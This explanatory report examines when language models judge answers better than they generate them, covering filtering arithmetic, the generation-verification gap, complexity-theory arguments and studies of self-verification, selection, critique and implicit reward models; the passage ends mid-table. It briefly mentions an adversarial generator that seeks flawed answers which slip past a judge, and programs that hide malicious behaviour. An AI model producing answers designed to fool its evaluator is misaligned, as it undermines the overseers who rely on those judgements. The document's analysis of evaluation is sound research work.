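# Which tasks language models judge better than they generate

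## What it means for a model to judge better than it generates

A language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue a piece of writing. People use these models to produce answers, such as a puzzle solution, a program or a summary, and to assess answers that already exist. Developers now rely on models to grade the output of other models, filter their own drafts, and supply judgements used to train later versions. Much of this practice is based on the expectation, familiar from everyday life and the theory of computation, that checking an answer is easier than finding one.

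The expectation can fail badly. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 rejected 113 of the 118 correct colourings of small graphs it was shown. A graph here is a set of points with lines between some of them, and a correct colouring gives different colours to any two points that a line joins. A short program can check this by comparing the colours at the two ends of each line. But Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained models on invented facts and found that the models could confirm a new fact before they could produce it. So whether a model judges better than it generates depends on the task, on what one counts as judging, and on how one measures it.

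### One puzzle in four forms

In the Game of 24, which Stechly and colleagues also used, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic, using each exactly once, to make 24. One of their instances uses 1, 1, 4 and 6.

**Generation** means producing an answer from the task statement alone. The model receives the four numbers and has to write an expression. GPT-4 offered 6 / (1 / 4), which does come to 24 but leaves out one of the two 1s. (6 × 4 × 1 × 1 would have done.)

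**Verification** means judging one answer as right or wrong. Now the prompt contains the expression 6 / (1 / 4), and the model must answer yes or no. The correct verdict is no, and to reach it the model must check both the value and the numbers used. A judge that checks only the value will accept the expression.

**Selection** means choosing the best of several candidate answers. If the task is to make 24 from 1, 1, 4 and 6, and the candidates are (6 − 1) × (4 − 1), 6 / (1 / (4 − 1)) and 6 × 4 × 1 × 1, the model should pick the last, since the others equal 15 and 18. Selection is easier than verification in one respect, because the judge only needs to rank the right answer first, even if it is much too harsh or too lenient about all three. But no judge can select a right answer if none of the candidates is right.

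**Critique** means saying in words what is wrong with an answer. Here, the critique would be that the expression uses only one 1 when the puzzle supplies two. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to answer, to say whether an answer has flaws, and to write the critique, and treated these as separate tasks. A model that rejects 6 / (1 / 4) because it miscalculates the value as 20 has verified correctly but failed at critique. A critique alone also doesn't show that the model judges the answer to be flawed. Saunders and colleagues had their models write one even for a perfect answer, and used a separate score to decide whether to ask for it.

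"Judging" refers to any of the last three forms. When a model judges its own answers without an outside tool, this is usually called self-verification. The colouring loop, by contrast, is a sound verifier, a program that accepts only correct answers.

### What a filter gains

The simplest use of a judge is as a filter: generate many answers, keep those that the judge accepts, and throw the rest away. Suppose that the model is right with probability p, and that the judge accepts right answers with probability a and wrong answers with probability b. A share pa of all answers is then both right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)b is wrong and accepted anyway. This gives

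accuracy among accepted answers = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The quantity b is the **false acceptance rate**, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. The **false rejection rate**, the share of right answers that it rejects, is 1 − a. (Papers on planning usually call these the false positive and false negative rates.)

Suppose a model gets a fraction p = 0.4 of its answers right, and a judge accepts a fraction a = 0.8 of the right answers and b = 0.3 of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, 400 are right, and the judge accepts 320 of them. It also accepts 180 of the 600 wrong ones. Of the 500 accepted answers, 320 are right, so accuracy rises from 0.4 to 0.64.

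Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a/b, the judge's acceptance rate for right answers divided by its rate for wrong ones. In the example, the odds go from 2:3 to 16:9. Accuracy therefore rises only when a exceeds b. A judge that accepts 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones leaves accuracy at 0.4, and a judge that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones lowers it.

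The formula depends on a and b only through their ratio, so it doesn't show how many right answers a strict judge rejects. A judge with a = 0.08 and b = 0.03 also gives 0.64, but it rejects 95% of the answers instead of half, including 92% of the right ones. That may not matter when it is easy to generate as many answers as needed. But if the number of attempts is fixed, rejecting a right answer can leave the system with a wrong one.

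The result also depends heavily on p. With the same judge and a model that is right one time in a hundred, accuracy among accepted answers is under 3%. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) uses the same formula to explain part of why models in its experiments recognised the members of a set much better than they could produce the set. The judging test was easier in this respect because it was balanced between members and non-members, while a model that has to come up with members itself often works in a space where few candidates qualify.

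### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the gain from filtering into a general measure. A generator writes many answers to each prompt, and a judge scores every answer. A weight function then turns each score into a weight: for a plain filter, 1 if the score reaches some threshold and 0 if it does not. The **generation-verification gap** is the average quality of the answers after this reweighting minus their average quality before it. Writing J for average quality, f for the generator and f[w] for the generator with its answers reweighted,

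gap = J(f[w]) − J(f).

For the judge in the example, the gap is 0.64 − 0.4 = 0.24. A positive gap means that judging raises the average quality of the answers. The definition allows the generator and judge to be different models, although self-improvement depends on the case where they are the same. It also allows degrees of quality between right and wrong. Song and colleagues show that the gap is always positive if, on every prompt, the weight correlates positively with true quality across the generator's answers. For a yes/no filter on right and wrong answers, this condition is a > b on every prompt.

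The comparison has to be made prompt by prompt, because a judge can raise accuracy over a mixed pool of questions without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 80% of the time and another never, and we collect 100 answers to each. The judge accepts every answer to the easy question and a random quarter of the answers to the hard one. It keeps 125 answers, 80 of them right, so accuracy over the whole pool rises from 0.4 to 0.64, as before. The whole gain comes from accepting fewer answers to the hard question. Song and colleagues reweight answers within each prompt and leave the mix of prompts alone, so their gap is correctly zero here. Any accuracy measured among accepted answers from a mixed pool can be inflated in this way.

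A second condition is that the generator's answers to a prompt must differ in quality, because otherwise reweighting them can't improve the result. A model that gives the same answer every time has a gap of zero with any judge.

The gap has an awkward property when the generator is already good. If a model is right 99% of the time, no judge can produce a gap above 0.01, and the few errors that remain are probably subtle and hard to catch. Song and colleagues therefore also define a **relative gap**, which divides the gain on each prompt by the room left for improvement (the best possible quality minus the generator's average on that prompt) and then averages over prompts. Here is the judge with a = 0.8 and b = 0.3 applied to generators of different strength, on the simplifying assumption that all prompts are equally hard:

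| Generator's accuracy | Accuracy after filtering | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.006 | 0.62 |

The judge is the same in every row, but the gap rises and then shrinks almost to zero. The relative gap avoids this collapse, as intended, but it still doesn't measure the judge alone, because it rises with the generator's accuracy even when a and b stay fixed. Real judges will seldom have fixed rates, because a better generator's mistakes are less obvious. Since we average after dividing, we generally can't calculate the relative gap from overall accuracy before and after filtering.

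### Why two accuracies cannot simply be subtracted

A model's accuracy as a generator can't be compared directly with its accuracy as a verifier, because guessing scores much higher on yes/no judgments. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, random guessing verifies with 50% accuracy, whereas random expressions for the Game of 24 almost never work. A model that generates at 40% and verifies at 55% is barely better than chance at verifying, and the 15-point difference doesn't show which task it does better.

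On an unbalanced test, a judge can score above 50% by always giving the more common answer. GPT-4 scored 72.4% when verifying 500 colourings, but 382 of them were wrong, so rejecting every one would have scored 76.4%.

Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of a judge that always gives the more common verdict. If 10% of the candidates are wrong, a verifier needs more than 90% accuracy to score above zero. The corrected scores for judging and generating are still not on the same scale, because on a test where half the candidates are wrong, a perfect verifier scores 0.5 and a perfect generator scores 1.

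An experimenter can also make a verifier look strong or weak by choosing different wrong answers for it to judge. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model will more readily reject "Banana" than "London" as the capital of France.

### Three measures

Studies of the question use three measures. The gain from filtering is the one already described, and the generation-verification gap is its general form.

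The gain from selection is how much better the answer a model picks scores than a random answer from the same candidates. In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled several answers from a model, scored a random one as its generation performance, and then had the model choose among them. Both scores have the same best and worst possible values because both come from the same pool, which removes the floor problem. The pool also consists of the model's own answers, which are what a model trying to improve itself would have to choose from. Picking a reference answer out of a list of distractors is a different test, because the reference answer may be one the model would never have written.

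Saunders and colleagues used a similar method, with two candidates in their main results. They argue that selection needs no agreed threshold for what counts as flawed, and that it compares answers to the same question, so a judge gets no credit for spotting hard questions. They extended the method to critique by having the model criticise each candidate and keeping the one with the less serious valid criticism. People rated the severity, or a program did on synthetic tasks, which gives the critic some outside help that the other judge does not get.

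Finally, Davidson and colleagues separately report how often the model produces the right answer and how often it gives the right verdict on candidates that someone else supplies. This fits a user who either asks a model for a fact or asks it to confirm one. Davidson and colleagues, too, call the difference between the two abilities a generation-verification gap, and they warn that the literature uses that name for several distinct phenomena. Below, this report uses the name as Song and colleagues do.

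The measures can disagree about the same model. In the earlier example, the generator has p = 0.4 and the judge has a = 0.8 and b = 0.3. For selection, the judge is given two independent answers and picks the one it accepts, choosing at random if it accepts both or neither.

| Measure | Generation | With judging, or judging alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from filtering | 0.40 | 0.64 | +0.24 |
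| Gain from selection, two candidates | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.12 |
| Separate accuracies, balanced test | 0.40 | 0.75 | +0.35 |
| Separate accuracies, floor subtracted | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.15 |

The selection figure is low partly because 36% of the pairs contain no right answer, so even a perfect judge would gain only 0.24 from two candidates, though it would gain more from a larger set. The last two rows describe the same behaviour but differ in sign. A claim that models judge better or worse than they generate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses, so the following sections give the measure with each result.

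## Task features said to make checking easier than solving

Researchers give different reasons why a model might judge better than it generates, partly because they have different tasks in mind. Davidson and colleagues sort generation-verification gaps into three classes. A **factual** gap is between recognising a fact and recalling it. A **computational** gap occurs when finding a solution takes a long search but checking one doesn't, as with a Sudoku. An **aesthetic** gap is between appreciating good work and producing it, as when a reader admires Shakespeare's prose but can't write anything like it. Only the aesthetic class lacks clear right answers, and only for facts can an experimenter easily trace an ability to particular training sentences.

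The classes help to sort results, but Davidson and colleagues define all three as having a gap, so the classes don't predict which tasks lack one. Graph colouring would count as computational, yet GPT-4 judged colourings very badly. Task features give more specific predictions. Named authors have argued for five of the nine features below. The other four (independent checks, an inverse operation, information on the page, and practice) are generalisations from experiments on particular tasks.

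| Feature | Judging should have the advantage when |
|---|---|
| Search cost | finding an answer takes a long search and checking it takes few steps |
| Share of right answers | few of the plausible answers are right |
| Independent checks | the check splits into small parts, with no running record to keep |
| Inverse operation | the judge can work back cheaply from the answer to the question |
| Scope of the claim | the verdict concerns one case, not every possible input |
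| Information on the page | the prompt contains everything the check needs |
| Clarity of the standard | people agree on what makes an answer good |
| Practice | the model met a lot of checking of this kind in training |
| Resemblance | wrong answers look unlike right ones |

### Search cost

The best-known argument comes from computational complexity, the study of how many steps it takes to solve problems. P is the class of yes/no problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check within such a bound. For example, deciding whether a graph can be coloured with three colours is in NP, because a correct colouring proves the "yes". Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, which would mean that checking is sometimes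 fast where solving is not. Davidson and colleagues trace the computational gap between generating and checking to this distinction and call generation "provably harder" for many problems, but P ≠ NP has not been proved.

The conjecture that P ≠ NP, even if true, would not show that verification is easier than generation in general. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth points out that NP contains, roughly, the problems whose solutions are easy to verify. The conjecture is therefore only that verification is easier than generation among problems where verification is easy.

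Complexity theory doesn't support the prediction that judging should help language models most on puzzles with many combinations and a short check, and help more as the puzzles grow. P and NP describe how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with input length, on the hardest inputs of each length. They don't determine how hard a typical puzzle of ordinary size is. For example, the Game of 24 has so few possible expressions that a program can try them all. The theory also assumes that the algorithm carries out every step correctly, but a model may call a colouring "incorrect" without comparing the two ends of any line. A model may also generate an answer without searching, by writing something that resembles solutions it has seen. So a proof that P ≠ NP would give us no information about any particular model's false acceptance or false rejection rate.

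If a slightly stronger version of the P ≠ NP conjecture is true, no fast procedure, including a model that samples its answers, can solve every instance of the hardest problems in NP. Each of these problems has a fast way to check a proposed solution, which a model could in principle learn.

### How many answers are right

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares generation, verification and selection by imagining a perfect device for each. If a device for one task can also do another, the first task is at least as hard as the second. A perfect verifier can select by testing each option in turn, but a perfect selector can't verify, because it works only when one of its options is right.

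Now suppose that a question has exactly one right answer. A perfect generator can then verify any candidate by producing the answer and comparing the two, so verifying is no harder than generating, as long as the comparison is easy. Going the other way, a perfect verifier can generate only by testing one candidate after another. If S is the set of all possible answers and A the set of right ones, drawing at random takes

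expected number of draws = |S| / |A|.

Random guessing takes a million draws on average when one answer in a million is right, and three when one in three is. Generation therefore gets easier as the share of right answers rises, but verification does not necessarily get easier. Chandak and colleagues compare this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge may be no easier to trace.

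Chandak and colleagues give the example of two graphs that are not isomorphic, so no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. A model can generate such a pair by drawing one graph with three lines and another with four. To verify an arbitrary pair, the judge may have to rule out a huge number of relabellings. They call this check NP-hard, which nobody has proved, though nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it either. The share of possible answers that are right does not by itself determine whether generating or checking is easier. For example, half of all whole numbers are odd, but checking whether a number is odd only requires looking at its last digit.

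A unique answer doesn't guarantee an easy check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where verifying the answer takes about as much work as solving the problem. The obvious way to verify the sum is to do it again, and a model that checks this way will be prone to the same errors it makes when solving.

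A language model doesn't draw strings at random, so the relevant share is that of acceptable answers among those it is likely to write. This share is the accuracy p in the filtering formula. It tends to be higher when a task has many acceptable answers, which leaves less room for any judge to improve accuracy.

Chandak and colleagues also measured the three abilities in Alibaba's Qwen models, on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options, and on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. Selecting among the options was much easier than verifying or generating, which had similar scores, and the smaller models were worse at verifying. The similarity depends partly on how many options each question has, so it is limited evidence that verifying a unique answer is about as hard as finding it. A model got credit for verification only if it accepted the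 right option and rejected every wrong one, each judged separately. A verifier that is right about each option 95% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 60% of ten-option questions.

### One case or every input

Wentworth also gives an example of a task where verification is harder than generation. Anyone who can program can write a one-line program that halts, meaning it eventually stops running, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

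Several commenters on the post objected. One argued that only awkward candidates are hard to judge, and that the judge can send those back. It is easy to make a pile of sand clearly more than six inches tall, and only a pile barely over six inches needs precise instruments, so the judge can ask for a taller one. Another commenter said that verifying, in the sense that matters for NP, means checking a proof. The generator should therefore supply a proof that its program halts, and the judge can reject any program whose proof is too hard to follow. A third complained that Wentworth had changed the task, because generating usually means finding a solution to a given problem, while his generator finds a problem that has a given solution.

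Wentworth replied that sending back awkward candidates works less well against an adversarial generator, which will look for flawed answers that don't seem awkward. The judge has to be right about any answer it might receive. As an everyday example, he said that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a program is secure. The first commenter accepted this for arbitrary software but pointed out that a claim about a particular vulnerability is easy to check, since the person making it can demonstrate the attack. He had looked at results from a contest for C programs that hide malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out. Another reader answered that confirming individual flaws never establishes that none are left.

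The exchange leads to a prediction both sides could accept, that a judge should do well on claims that a single example settles, such as "this program fails on an empty list", and worse on claims about all inputs, such as "this program is correct". Programs and long proofs should then be harder to verify than a filled-in puzzle, and a critique that names a flaw should be easier to trust than a verdict that there is none. Someone who writes a program also has to get every input right, but can choose a simple design whose correctness is obvious, while the judge has to assess whatever design it is given.

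### Carrying out the check

Two checks of the same length can make different demands on a model. When a judge checks a graph colouring, each comparison is independent, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. To check a plan, the judge has to track the state after each step to decide whether the next step is allowed, so one mistake can lead it to misjudge every later step. Experiments on plans suggest that this state tracking is a separate source of difficulty.

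Even when checks are independent, a judge is more likely to make a mistake somewhere as their number grows. Suppose a judge gets each comparison right 99% of the time. It will wrongly reject about a third of correct colourings of a graph with 40 lines, because it has to get all 40 comparisons right. If one line joins two points of the same colour, it will catch that error 99% of the time. A judge that works this way should therefore wrongly reject a larger share of correct answers as the answers get longer.

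Experiments with word problems suggest a different shortcut, in which the judge starts from the answer and works back to a number given in the question. This helps if the reverse calculation is easier than the original one, as when we substitute a proposed root into an equation instead of solving it. But checking can also be harder than generating. One of the replies to Wentworth gives the example of semiprimes, which are products of two primes. Multiplying two primes generates a semiprime, but verifying that a large number is one requires factoring it, as far as the commenter could see. Wei's 900-digit sum can be checked by subtraction, which takes as much work as addition but might catch a mistake that the model would repeat if it added the numbers again.

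Some checks also need facts that the prompt doesn't contain. A judge can compare a summary with the article it summarises, but to check the name of a capital city it must rely on what it learned in training. Supplying the missing information can improve grading. Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), grade answers to the MATH problems with and without the reference answer. Its agreement with a rule-based checker, measured by Scott's π (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect), was 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with it. A Qwen model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference.

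The reference answer supplies a missing fact and also replaces judging mathematics with the much easier task of matching two answers. But someone must already know the answer, so the method cannot be used when a model filters its own attempts at an unsolved problem. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Chandak and colleagues found that judges without a reference overestimated accuracy, often because they accepted answers that looked right on the surface. GPT-4's errors on colourings were in the opposite direction, even though the prompt included every colour and every line. Having all the information in the prompt may be necessary for a reliable check, but it is not enough.

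### Clear standards, and Wei's five conditions

Wei's essay is mainly about which tasks AI systems will learn to solve. He argues that the ease of training a system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which he calls "verifier's law", and he lists five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
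3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

Wei treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to build an environment for training by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and an outside signal rewards the better ones. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one. Checking a proposed packing is quick and exact, and it gives the size of the outer hexagon, which can be used to rank packings.

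A task can meet all of these conditions without a language model doing the checking. Graph colouring fully meets the first four, yet GPT-4 judged colourings badly without outside help. Conversely, a model may recognise a fact that no program can confirm without a database. Wei notes that an answer key or a good set of test cases can make a tedious check trivial, but these help a model's own judgment only if the model has access to them.

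His examples of tasks that are hard to verify still help predict how well models judge unaided. He says that following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it, which suggests that a model that only reads such programs will judge them little better than it writes them. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. A new diet is easy to propose, but learning whether it is good for most people would take years and could not be done by reading the proposal.

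Wei's first condition, a clear standard, also matters when a model is the judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) uses the term "fuzzy tasks" for tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Without agreed criteria, two good judges may reasonably disagree. If people err in a consistent direction, a model can agree with them perfectly and still judge badly. This makes the aesthetic gap of Davidson and colleagues hard to test, because the ground truth in such tests is usually somebody's preference.

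Calling a task "fuzzy" can hide other reasons it is hard to verify. A diet has a fairly clear standard, better health, but checking whether it works is very slow. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, considers tasks for which collecting feedback on the outcome may be unsafe. The standard for such a task may be clear and the test quick, but nobody should run it. A model that could judge the answer by reading it would be valuable there, but its judgments would be hard to validate for the same reason.

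### Practice at checking

Training data probably contains many more finished answers than worked checks of wrong ones, and the balance probably differs by task. If practice matters, a model should judge best where it has seen a lot of judging. The controlled experiments of Davidson and colleagues vary how often a model sees a fact, not how much judging it sees, and their models never saw the verification questions in training. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) test the effect of practice more directly in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained models to tell right answers from wrong ones and tested whether this also taught them to produce right ones.

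A reward model is a model that scores answers, usually so that training or filtering can favour the better ones. Razin and colleagues study **implicit reward models**, which have no separate scoring component. The score is a measure of how much more likely the trained model is to write the answer than a reference model, normally the same model before this training. With π for the trained model, π_ref for the reference and β for a positive constant, the score of answer y to prompt x is

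r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

Raising an answer's score therefore means raising the probability that the model writes it. One might expect such a model to learn to solve a task in the course of learning to judge it, and to judge poorly where solving is hard. Razin and colleagues prove that it need not. They call r a verifier with margin δ if, on every prompt, each correct answer scores at least δ above each wrong one. Writing C(x) for the set of correct answers, they show that r can be such a verifier even if

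π(C(x) | x) ≤ π_ref(C(x) | x) · exp(δ/β).

So the chance of writing a correct answer may have grown by no more than a constant factor.

A new model can be built from a reference model by multiplying the probabilities of the correct answers by exp(δ/β), then dividing all the probabilities by a number Z so that they add up to 1. If an answer's score is β times the log of the ratio of its new probability to its reference probability, every correct answer scores exactly δ above every wrong one, because dividing by Z lowers every score by the same amount, β ln Z. Since Z is at least 1, the total probability of the correct answers grows by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts and that factor is 1,000, the new model ranks every correct answer above every wrong one but still writes a correct one at most once in a million attempts.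 The score depends on how much a probability has changed, so an answer can score high and still be very unlikely.

The theorem establishes that such a judge exists, but not whether training would find it. Razin and colleagues therefore trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on Hamiltonian cycles. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to its start, and finding one is among the hardest problems in NP. Each prompt described a graph that had at least one such cycle. The model saw pairs of orderings of the points, only one of which formed a cycle, and learned to score that one higher. It ranked all the training pairs and 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, averaged over three runs. When asked to generate a cycle, it produced no correct one for any graph in either set.

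This is a clear case of judging without generating, but choosing between two candidates is the easier kind of judging, since guessing is right half the time. The task also has several other features said to make checking easier. The check is short, it splits into one comparison per step of the route, and the prompt contains the whole graph. Razin and colleagues had no reason to include a model without practice, so the experiment can't show that practice alone made the difference. It does show that a small model can learn a mechanical check from labelled examples, so GPT-4's failure on colourings looks less like a fixed limit of language models. Wei's conditions also matter for the labels, because a program that can check answers can produce as many labelled pairs as a developer wants for training a judge.

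### Wrong answers that resemble right ones

Absurd wrong answers, like "Banana" for the capital of France, make a judge's false acceptance rate look low. To measure how much the options in published multiple-choice tests can reveal the right answer, Chandak and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick the right option without seeing the questions.

| Test | Accuracy without the question | Chance |
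|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 83% | 50% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 41% | 10% |

MMLU-Pro includes extra wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, which raised the number of options from four to ten. That should have made guessing harder, but the accuracy of Chandak and colleagues' model without the question went up slightly. They had trained it to find cues in the options, and a model given the question may not use them. Still, a high selection score on a test like this could come partly from the style of the options.

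Checking is predicted to be harder when a model judges its own answers. The model found its wrong answers likely enough to write, so few of them will be obviously wrong. If whatever led the model to an error also makes the error look right when the model judges it, the model will wrongly accept its own mistakes more often than mistakes made by others.

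## The same models measured on several kinds of task

Comparing separate papers is a poor test of these predictions because the models, prompts and measure all change along with the task. Three studies avoid this by giving the same models several tasks and using one measure throughout. Their models date from 2022 to 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, so the size of each gain is now mostly of historical interest. The studies are still the most direct evidence that the gap depends on the task, and two larger studies from 2025 help to interpret them.

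### Answering, judging and critiquing on one scale

Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned five models of different strength to answer, judge and critique. Their main task was topic-based summarisation, in which the model summarises one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. They added four tasks that a program can mark:

| Task | What the model writes | What a valid critique names |
|---|---|---|
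| Addition | the sum of two six-digit numbers | a wrong digit and its correct value |
| 3-SAT | true/false values that satisfy a logical formula | a clause that the values don't satisfy |
| Alphabetising | a list of words in order | a missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order |
| RACE | answers to multiple-choice questions about a passage | a question with a wrong answer, and the right one |

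A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each offering three conditions of which at least one must hold.

All three abilities are scored by the quality of an answer, so we can subtract one score from another. For generation, the answer is a single sample. For the other two, it is the better of two samples according to the judge or the critique.

Selecting an answer by judging or by critique beat taking a single answer, except when a model couldn't do the task at all. Judging did better than critique on summaries and 3-SAT, and critique did better on addition and RACE. Saunders and colleagues put alphabetising in neither group. On summaries, judging kept about the same lead at every model size.

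On the synthetic tasks, part of this follows from the method. A program decides there whether each critique is valid, so a right answer can never lose to a false criticism. Take the pairs with one right and one wrong answer. If the model names a real flaw in the wrong answer with probability q, and the choice is random otherwise, it keeps the right answer with probability

q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2.

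The critic's score is never below one half and rises above it as soon as the model finds any real flaws, whereas a judge can score below one half. If the critic finds a real flaw in 60% of the wrong answers, the judge has to choose correctly in more than 80% of these pairs to beat it. Judging's win on 3-SAT is therefore better evidence than its loss on addition and RACE. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge the critic's advantage but expect it to be small for large models.

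Saunders and colleagues interpret a lead for judging as a sign that the model knows something about the flaw that it doesn't put into words. For summaries, they also suggest a less interesting explanation, that the judge may recognise the writing style of a labeller whose summaries often have flaws. They picked synthetic tasks on which a critique is easier to check than an answer, and adjusted the difficulty so that most models would sometimes succeed. Both choices make a gain from selection more likely than it would be on an arbitrary task.

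### One pick out of four

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024, *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*) got a much less favourable result when they tested 14 models on four existing benchmarks. GSM8K has 1,319 mathematical word problems, and TriviaQA has 17,944 trivia questions, which the models had to answer from memory. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and an answer counts only if it is both truthful and informative. MT-Bench has 160 open-ended instructions, and GPT-4 grades the responses from 0 to 10.

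Jiang and colleagues had each model choose among four of its own answers to each question, then compared its pick with a random one of the four. The table gives the random answer's score and then the picked answer's score for some of the models. The scores are percentages in the first five rows, except for MT-Bench, and in the last two.

| Model | GSM8K | TriviaQA | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
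| Llama-2 7B, base | 9.2 → 8.6 | 37.1 → 20.2 | 3.34 → 3.25 | 30.5 → 25.8 |
| Llama-2 70B, base | 44.0 → 46.2 | 53.2 → 56.4 | 4.87 → 4.75 | 28.9 → 29.4 |
| Llama-2 70B, chat | 42.5 → 36.6 | 47.8 → 46.2 | 6.65 → 6.48 | 48.6 → 49.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.3 → 76.4 | 67.1 → 69.2 | 8.44 → 8.61 | 65.7 → 66.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 → 94.3 | 79.9 → 80.1 | not tested | 77.4 → 79.1 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 13.3 → 14.4 | 28.7 → 34.5 | 2.02 → 1.96 | 20.1 → 26.1 |
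| Flan-UL2 | 21.6 → 22.1 | 52.7 → 56.9 | 1.98 → 2.14 | 31.3 → 36.1 |

Excluding the two Flan models, Jiang and colleagues report no significant gain in 54 of 56 tests, though the count should be 53 of 55 because they left out GPT-4 Turbo on MT-Bench. The two exceptions were Llama-2 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both on TriviaQA. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could produce two or three such exceptions.

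Llama-2 7B lost 17 points on TriviaQA by choosing among four answers. Picking at random would have lost nothing, so the model either preferred wrong answers or often failed to name a choice, which is scored as picking the worst answer. Such failures were rare on average, often under 5%. This model also made the TriviaQA average negative (−1.0 points), since the other 13 models gained 0.2 points on average.

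A gain that isn't statistically significant may still be real. On GSM8K, Llama-2 70B gained 2.2 points with a p-value of 0.12, meaning that a gain this large would turn up about 12% of the time if selection did nothing. A gain of roughly three points would have been significant. On TriviaQA, some p-values look too large for the number of questions. Llama-2 13B gained 1.4 points, or about 250 questions out of 17,944. A paired test would give a p-value of at most about 0.03, even if the random and the selected answer had differed in correctness on every question, but the reported value is 0.07. Perhaps the test used only some of the questions.

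The stronger models also did better than the main result suggests. Jiang and colleagues single out Llama-3 70B, its instruction-tuned version, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and 14 of the 15 changes for these four were positive. The changes were all small, and the four models were singled out after the results were in, but this looks more like a weak ability to select than no ability.

Jiang and colleagues gave the Llama-2 chat models two or three times as many worked examples of choosing, and on TriviaQA and MT-Bench also examples with written-out reasoning, but selection's gains over generation stayed small or negative. Selection did improve when wrong answers were easier to rule out. On TriviaQA, it beat generation by a large margin when the researchers replaced wrong candidates with correct answers to other questions. It also improved on GSM8K when they multiplied or divided wrong answers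 by 100. This fits the prediction that models judge worse when wrong answers resemble right ones.

The Flan models made significant gains of four to six points on the factual questions in TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, but gained about a point or less on the arithmetic in GSM8K. Most language models learn autoregressively, by predicting each next piece of text from what comes before it. Flan-T5-XXL instead learned to fill in missing stretches of text, and Flan-UL2 learned from a mixture of similar tasks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that autoregressive training favours generating over judging. But they warn that the models' training data differed too, and two models aren't enough to separate these causes.

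### Filtering answers to word problems, trivia and sudoku

Song and colleagues measured the generation-verification gap on base models only, because later training on instructions and preferences could confuse the comparison. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. They tried several judging methods. In one, the model answers only "Correct" or "Incorrect", and its probability of "Correct" is the score. In others, it writes a short justification before giving a yes/no verdict or a score from 1 to 10. In a tournament, it compares answers in pairs until one is left.

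On GSM8K and the harder MATH problems, the judges that wrote a justification produced a positive gap for every medium-sized and large model. The gaps were modest, with no single method reaching eight points on GSM8K, though keeping only the answers that passed several judges raised the best gap to about nine. The single-word judge was less reliable. For Qwen-1.5 14B, keeping the fifth of answers it scored highest lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. Song and colleagues say that small models can't improve this way and give three examples, but their figures clearly support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. Most gaps for the other two, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, were slightly positive.

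They then tried two other tasks. The first was answering 3,610 factual questions from Natural Questions. They expected no gap, arguing that a fact either appeared in a model's training data or didn't, so judging would add nothing. The second was solving 288 sudokus on 4-by-4 grids, each with one solution. They expected checking these to be much easier than solving them. The table shows two Qwen-2 models on all three tasks, with accuracy before filtering and the gap in points.

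| Task | Judge | Qwen-2 7B | Qwen-2 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | single word | 76.4%, +4.7 | 81.7%, +2.4 |
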